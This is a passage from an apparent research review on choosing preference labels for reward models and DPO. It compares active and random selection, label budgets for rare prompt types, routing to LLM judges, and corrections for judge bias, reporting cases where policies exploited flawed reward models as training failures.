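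The reduction in labels also depends on whether the goal is a good policy or a good reward model. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 actively chosen labels to match the full set, only a third fewer. The headline claim of needing one-sixth of the data therefore overstates the reduction for someone who wants a reward model.

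None of this tests coverage directly, because nobody removed any type of prompt from the pool beforehand. RewardBench 2 was not part of the pool, so it is a better check than a held-out sample of UltraFeedback would be, and its safety and mathematics categories could serve as a rough guide to particular types. But the comparison of rules uses average scores, which can hide a loss in one category. A single run per rule would not have been enough to show such a loss anyway, because the safety score varies so much between seeds.

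### Good data for a policy, poor data for a reward model

DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, so a team that compared selection rules only by the policies they produced would have picked it.

This is probably because DPO and reward model training use preference labels differently. DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a policy can improve just by writing more like the 32-billion-parameter model. A reward model has to distinguish good responses from bad ones, whoever wrote them. If every preferred response in its training data comes from one model and every rejected response from another, it can fit the labels perfectly by recognising the two models' writing styles, which is of little use on a benchmark whose responses come from other models. Melikidze and colleagues similarly blame the lack of variety in DeltaQwen's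 data.

Infomax shows a milder version of the opposite pattern. It mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. Its preferred responses scored 3.7 on average, compared with 4.5 for random selection, so the policy learned to imitate mediocre answers and improved by 0.016. The reward model trained on the same labels was about as good as the one trained on randomly selected data, since a reward model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers. When the policy was trained on infomax data with another method, IPO, it collapsed, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

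The quality gap between paired responses explains the policy results fairly well. Double Thompson sampling chose two excellent responses with a small gap, and its policy barely improved. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired excellent responses with bad ones, and their policies improved a great deal. The gap does not explain the reward model results, because DeltaQwen has a larger gap than random selection, but its reward model did much worse.

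Even DeltaQwen's lead as a source of policy data depends on the benchmark and the training method. The lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, the helpfulness benchmark, where scores moved much more than on the other three. On those three, DeltaQwen gained an average of 0.077 and DRTS 0.083, a difference within the noise. With IPO and with SimPO, a third training method, DeltaQwen did worse than random selection.

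A good policy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model trained on the same labels will work on unfamiliar prompts. The policy may do well because it has copied a strong model's style, while the reward model would fail when used to score different responses.

### Entropy selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues compared random selection with Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which ranks prompts by entropy and then pairs by reward gap. The rule chooses prompts as well as pairs, so it could in principle affect coverage. The policy generated new responses throughout training, and a reward model or a language model from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels.

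The experiment covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three seeds per arm. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version. To check general ability, they also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows 8 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
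|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
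| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. It did better in all six comparisons with GPT-5 models as judges, which provided the best labels in the experiment. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, the policy trained on actively selected data did no better than the model it started from. In the harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini, active selection preserved general ability slightly better on all three models but gave lower win rates.

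Active selection looked most useful where training sometimes failed badly. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness, random selection reduced its general ability by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while active selection reduced it by almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may work as a safeguard for fragile models.

The evidence that active selection protects against collapse is thin. In the first of these cases, the spread of the three random-selection results suggests that one run collapsed and the other two were fine. A single collapse among the six runs would fall in the random arm half the time by chance. Over the whole experiment, random selection lost more than nine points on average in six combinations, and active selection did so in three. Two combinations appear in both counts, so only the random arm collapsed in four combinations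 and only the active arm in one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

The collapses also show how misleading a win rate can be. As one Gemma model trained against the Beaver reward model, its responses shrank from about 206 characters until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A Llama model trained against DeBERTa answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election. In both cases the reward model gave high scores to responses that no person would have preferred, so better prompt selection alone would not have fixed the problem.

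Each cycle of choosing data and training on it took an average of 181 seconds with active selection and nine seconds with random selection. This difference matters little when people supply the labels. If a cycle collects 64 labels, active selection adds less than three seconds per label, which is little compared with the time a person needs to read two responses. When a model supplies the labels, the extra computation could easily cost more than the labels it saves.

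The negative result has limits that Oh and colleagues largely acknowledge. They tested one active rule on two preference datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained policies directly with DPO, so they had no new reward model whose accuracy they could measure. They did not withhold any prompt types or report results by type.

The results probably differ from those in ActiveUltraFeedback because the responses came from different sources. Both the two-stage rule and DeltaUCB look for pairs with a large gap, but the two-stage rule chose among responses from the current policy, while DeltaUCB chose among responses from 30 different models. Melikidze and colleagues found that DRTS improved the policy by 0.112 with all 30 models, by 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and by only 0.017 with the 15 largest. A rule for choosing pairs helps little when all the candidates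 are of similar quality. However, generating the responses from all 30 models took an estimated 600 hours of GPU time, compared with 32 for the selection itself. Random selection would have needed only two of the 30 responses to each prompt.

### Head-to-head tests on other prompts

A few experiments have compared active and random selection on prompts from outside the pool. The table includes the two above and the two others that come closest to meeting the standard in some respect.

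| Experiment | Runs per arm | Test prompts from elsewhere | Results for rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | One for most rules, five for two | RewardBench 2 | No |
| Oh and colleagues | Three | General benchmarks, for policies only | No |
| Melo and colleagues | Five | News summaries | No |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | 50 | None | No |

The most direct evidence comes from tests on news summaries. Melo and colleagues' method needed fewer labels than random selection, while Gleave and Irving's simpler rules made no significant difference. Neither result suggests that active selection harms accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, but both cover only one small shift, from one kind of summary to another.

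*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* has by far the most repetitions, enough to detect small differences between selection rules, but it measures performance only on new examples of familiar types.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests reward models on several other datasets. It does not compare selection rules, though its design would suit a comparison between active and random selection.

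The full experiment may not require new labels. Melikidze and colleagues had a judge score all 30 responses to every prompt before applying any selection rule. With such data, researchers could sort the prompts by type, remove some types from the pool, run each rule on the rest, and use the stored scores to test the resulting reward models on the removed types. The judge's mistakes would affect both arms, and people would still need to check a sample of its judgments on the removed types. Most of the remaining resources would go to training enough reward models to distinguish the effects of the selection rules from variation between seeds.

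## Dividing the label budget between current and unfamiliar prompts

No experiment has yet measured how much active selection hurts a reward model's performance on withheld prompt types, but developers still have to decide how many labels each type should get. The example below uses hypothetical figures to show why this decision matters.

Suppose a common type of prompt makes up 95% of current use and a rare type 5%, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels. The reward model's error on a type is 1/n after n labels on that type, and 1 if it has none. Labels on one type teach the model nothing about the other. If the common type gets n₁ labels and the rare type n₂, the average error over current use is

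0.95/n₁ + 0.05/n₂.

This is lowest when n₁/n₂ equals the square root of 0.95/0.05, about 4.4, which gives 813 labels to the common type and 187 to the rare type. The rare type gets about 19% of the labels, almost four times its 5% share of use, because its early labels reduce error far more than the 900th label on the common type does.

| Division of labels | Common type | Rare type | Error at 95/5 | Error if use moves to 60/40 |
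|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-directed rule that skips the rare type | 1,000 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| Random selection | 950 | 50 | 0.0020 | 0.0086 |
| Policy-directed rule with 100 labels reserved | 900 | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| Lowest error on current use | 813 | 187 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |
| Lowest error after the move | 550 | 450 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |

Efficient selection can therefore also be more robust. The division that minimises current error has a third of random selection's error after the move. Some of this advantage remains even if the developer buys only enough labels to match random selection's current error of 0.0020. That takes 718 labels divided in the same ratio, and the error after the move is 0.0040, less than half of random selection's error after the move.

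A rule that skips the rare type does far worse. Reserving 100 labels for that type cuts overall error after the move from 0.40 to 0.0047 and raises error on the common type by 11%, from 1/1,000 to 1/900. Skipping the rare type is already a mistake when it makes up 5% of use, as the first row shows. A policy-directed rule would skip the rare type only if its prompt distribution left that type out or if the reward model were confidently wrong about it.

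### How quickly errors fall, and what transfers

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derive the general form of this division. They model the error on group g as

σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term is what only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is what examples from any group reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains. If γ_g is the group's share of use, its best share of the examples is proportional to

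(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

With p = 1 and equal σ, this is the square-root rule in the example, which gives the rare type 187 of the 1,000 labels. If errors fall more slowly as labels are added, the rare type should get fewer, 123 with p = 0.5 and 64 with p = 0.1. On five datasets of images, book reviews, student records and census data, the fitted values of p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. None of these datasets involved preference labels, but the fitted values suggest that 187 is at the high end. A harder type should get more labels. With p = 1, a rare type that needs four times as many labels to reach the same error should get 315.

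Because the total number of labels is fixed, the second term drops out, and transfer between types doesn't change the best division in this model. But the model applies only once every type has some examples, and transfer matters most for a type that has none. If each label on one type is worth a tenth of a label on the other, the rare type has an error of 0.01 instead of 1 without any labels of its own, and average error after the move is 0.0046. Reserving 100 labels for the rare type lowers that average only to 0.0028.

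It is hard to guess which types of prompt a reward model can learn to judge from labels on other types. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of fixed size in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether none or all of its fine-tuning images came from them. A skin-lesion model lost almost ten points of accuracy on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any from that source. The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation was a better guide to which outcome occurred than a group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy on the group, neither of which predicted it.

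These were classifiers of images and online comments, not reward models. The theory behind the result compares the groups' representations separately for each correct label. Two types of prompt that need opposite answers can therefore be far apart by this measure even when their unlabelled features overlap completely. A developer needs at least a few labels on a type of prompt to check whether it transfers.

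### Minimums and random shares

The simplest protection is a minimum number of labels for every known prompt type. Rolf and colleagues found that average loss rose sharply when one group supplied less than a tenth of the training images in one dataset, or less than a fifth in another. Between the extremes, average loss barely changed, although the loss on each group changed considerably. Similarly, in the example, increasing the labels on the rare type from 100 to 300 reduces error after the move from 0.0047 to 0.0022, while current error stays within 9% of its lowest value.

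Giving the existing labels on rare types more weight in training may cost less than collecting new ones. Rolf and colleagues found that this can help when a group is badly underrepresented, but less than collecting a better mix does. Reweighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few labels, and it can't help with types that have no labels.

A pilot sample can help set the minimum. In one test, the same researchers drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, estimated how quickly error fell for each, and chose the next sample to minimise the larger of the two predicted errors. This gave a lower worst-genre error than equal shares or shares in proportion to the population, without raising average error. But the recommendation was unstable: for a new sample of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilots. A developer who relies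 on such an estimate would be wise to keep a fixed minimum share as well.

Some developers already balance their preference data. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes human-labelled preference prompts balanced across all general visual abilities. This shows that balancing is practical, but the report's account of the data does not compare the balanced set with an unbalanced one.

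Minimums require more labels as the list of types grows; 100 labels for each of 50 types would use 5,000. They also guarantee labels only for types on the list. Assigning a share of the labels to randomly drawn prompts covers the rest of the pool, but with few labels per type. If the developer in the example used 100 of the 1,000 labels on random prompts and used the rule to assign the others to the common type, the rare type would get about five. Error after the move would be 0.081, much lower than 0.40 but far higher than the 0.0047 from reserving all 100 for that type.

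A random share also limits the weights needed to correct for selection bias. If a tenth of all labels come from random draws, every prompt has at least a tenth of the chance of being selected that it would have under fully random selection, so no label needs a weight above ten. The developer can also test the reward model on each random batch before training on it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on the pool, and the developer doesn't have to pay for separate test labels.

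No experiment reviewed here tested a mixture of random and active selection for preference labels. The best support for one is indirect. Oh and colleagues found that fully random selection did about as well as their active rule, so using random selection for part of the label budget may do little harm. They suggest that a well-pretrained policy already writes varied and informative responses, so even a random selection of them is diverse. This explains variety among responses but not among prompts.

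### Prompts for types missing from the pool

Neither a minimum nor a random share can cover a prompt type that is absent from the pool. Someone has to write prompts of that type, as InstructGPT's labellers did, or generate them with a language model.

The two existing sources of prompts in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) covered explicit constraints and open-ended writing, but not decisions under uncertainty. The researchers filled that gap by generating prompts for specific domains, including 133 on corporate governance, 118 on cybersecurity and 98 on emergency response. A language model audited 200 of the generated prompts and found meaningful uncertainty or missing information in 96.5% of them. The audit shows that the prompts had the intended form, but not that they resemble what users will ask or that labels on them improve a reward model.

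It is safer to have the policy answer the generated prompts and pay labellers to compare its answers than to make pairs by inserting errors into good responses. Inserting an error provides a preference label without a labeller, since the damaged copy is treated as the worse one. However, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* cites several studies in which reward models trained on such pairs generalised badly because they learned to recognise the edits. A developer would be especially likely to miss this problem on an unfamiliar type of prompt, with no ordinary labelled pairs to test on.

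### Waiting until usage moves

A developer could also hold back part of the budget and buy labels when a new type of request appears. This avoids guessing which type that will be, but the reward model is unreliable on those requests until the labels arrive. Suppose the developer in the example uses 900 labels on the common type and holds back 100. Use then shifts to 60/40, collecting the labels takes six weeks, and the reward model stays in service for 26 weeks after the shift. Average error over that period is about 0.10. If the developer had used 20 of the 100 labels on the rare type beforehand, it would be about 0.008. The first few labels reduce error the most, so when nobody knows which type will grow, it is sensible to buy a small minimum for each type now and hold back a larger sum.

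There seems to be no published experiment on relabelling after usage has changed. The closest evidence is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues built a preference dataset in eight rounds. In each round they tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs. For every pair the model ranked wrongly, they fetched up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool. For a correct ranking they fetched fewer, depending on the model's confidence, with only one new pair at 95% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as context.

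Unlike selection by uncertainty, this procedure finds mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence, because it starts from known errors. It could adapt to a change in usage if people labelled a small sample of recent requests in each round. Without that sample, it would have no known errors on new types of request to start from.

Label quality mattered a great deal. In tests of the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over using them without such examples. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while people who also had written guidance for each comparison, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2. Labellers are least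 likely to know the right answer on unfamiliar prompts, so a developer may do better to buy fewer labels for these prompts and pay for more time on each.

### Outliers and uncertain comparisons

Some methods look for unfamiliar cases automatically. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues use an energy score, calculated from a model's outputs, to flag examples that the reward model may misjudge. They then collect trusted feedback on those examples and update both the reward model and the policy. They report better results for the policy on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and for the reward model on RewardBench.

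Gains on general benchmarks don't prove that the flags found new types of prompt. In the earlier test with translated text, an energy score was worse at detecting changed prompts than changed responses. LeVine and colleagues chose that score partly because it needs only the reward model's outputs. They did not measure an input's distance from the training data because developers often don't release those data. A team that trained its own reward model has the data and can measure this distance directly.

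Flagging unusual responses seems to find reward model errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a language model's next-token predictions to flag responses unlike those in the preference data. On pairs of flagged responses, a reward model agreed with the stronger model used as the standard only 58% of the time, so labeling such pairs would correct many mistakes. The test does not show whether a similar flag would work for prompts.

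The best-documented alternative leaves the reward model unchanged and sends the comparisons it is uncertain about to a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the reward model, trained on 6,766 preference pairs to compare two responses directly. Its last layer produced an uncertainty estimate much like the ellipsoid score. Comparisons with uncertainty above a threshold went to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table shows results for this method and for sending DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen comparisons.

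| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain comparisons sent | Accuracy, random comparisons sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. Sending it 44% of the RM-Bench comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, therefore captured 69% of the possible gain, against 45% when the comparisons were chosen at random. Most of the improvement came in mathematics and code, where the reward model had been weakest. Despite the doubts about uncertainty estimates in general, this one was useful on data outside its training set. But on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, choosing by uncertainty reached only 65.3% accuracy,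 against 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Policies trained with this system also tended to do better, but by a smaller margin. With 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when those comparisons were chosen at random and 28.1% with no judge. One of the random runs, with 6% of comparisons sent, scored 26.5%, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

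Routing can protect users while a developer waits for labels, but it does not train the reward model. The judge is slow and has to be run again each time a similar comparison comes up. Sending it 44% of the RM-Bench comparisons made the evaluation take almost six times as long. The researchers suggest training the reward model on the judge's answers or sending the most uncertain comparisons to people, either of which would turn routing into a form of active selection.

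### When the labeller is a biased model

Cheap labels from a model judge could fill the minimums for dozens of prompt types, but judges have systematic biases, such as favouring long answers. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how active selection can make these biases worse. Suppose a judge overstates the preference for the longer answer by ten percentage points on writing prompts and understates it by ten points on tax prompts. On an even mix of the two, the errors cancel and the judge appears well calibrated. If a selection rule takes 90% of its comparisons from writing prompts, the average error is eight points in favour of longer answers, and the reward model learns to reward length.

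Their remedy is to choose comparisons that separate human preferences from the judge's bias. The useful information in a set of judge labels is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information that the labels appear to give about human preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every selected pair, the labels can't show which quality the judge liked. Including pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter makes the two effects distinguishable. The method also gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy.

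Du and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured how much reward the resulting policy lost, using a reference model of human preferences. The loss was 29% lower than under a matched rule that ignored the overlap, and 59% lower than under random selection. Accuracy on human choices was nearly the same, at 58.3% for the new method and 58.2% for the other two.

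The method is least suited to unfamiliar prompts because it relies on earlier comparisons labelled by both people and judges, and a new type of request has none. It used 8,575 of these comparisons to describe the judges' biases, and the budgets above don't include them. In a simulation with fewer earlier comparisons, the simpler rule did better instead.

Adding a few human labels to a large set of judge labels doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a judge prefers the first of two kinds of answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time. Pooling 10,000 judge labels with 200 human labels gives 69.6%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead have the judge also label the pairs that people labeled. They calculate the difference in training loss between the two sets of labels and subtract it from the loss on all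 the judge's labels. In this example, the correction would remove the 20-point bias, but with only 200 human labels the standard error would be about five points.

Their correction also reweights the human-labelled pairs if the responses came from a different model. It doesn't adjust for different prompts, so a correction learned on cover letters could be wrong for tax questions. Each prompt type that depends on a judge therefore needs some human labels of its own. *DIAL* (2026) uses such labels to set how much weight the judge's preferences get, and relies more on the human data where the judge predicts human preferences poorly.

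*RLTHF* (2025) uses human labellers to check the judge's likely mistakes. It trains a reward model on the judge's labels, then sends people the pairs where the reward model's scores contradict the label or only weakly support it. This should catch occasional mistakes. But if the judge makes the same mistake on every tax question, the reward model will learn it, and its scores will support the wrong labels.

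### If usage never moves

Labels reserved for unfamiliar prompts are wasted if nobody ever sends those prompts. In the example, the unfamiliar type already makes up 5% of use, so the benefit of the reserve outweighs the loss immediately. For a type with no users today, reserving 100 of the 1,000 labels raises error on current use from 0.0010 to 0.0011, with no benefit unless the type appears.

Whether it is worthwhile to reserve labels for unfamiliar prompts depends on how likely use is to shift toward those prompts, how large the shift would be, and how much of what the reward model learns from one group of prompts transfers to the other. The table shows how likely the shift must be for the reserved labels to reduce expected error.

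| Type's share of use after the move | No transfer | Each label worth a tenth on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 9% | 0.1% | 23% |

Without transfer, the reserve is worthwhile even if a shift in usage is very unlikely. The objection is serious if there is some transfer, particularly for a type that would remain small. A jump from nothing to 40% would also be extreme compared with recent changes in usage. The 9% row is closer to what happened with media requests to ChatGPT.

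The developer can limit the waste by buying the reserve in stages. Twenty labels on a new type of prompt, used first as a test, give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about ten percentage points. This is too imprecise to reveal a small weakness, but it can detect a reward model that usually picks the wrong response. If accuracy looks normal, the rest of the reserve can go to another type.
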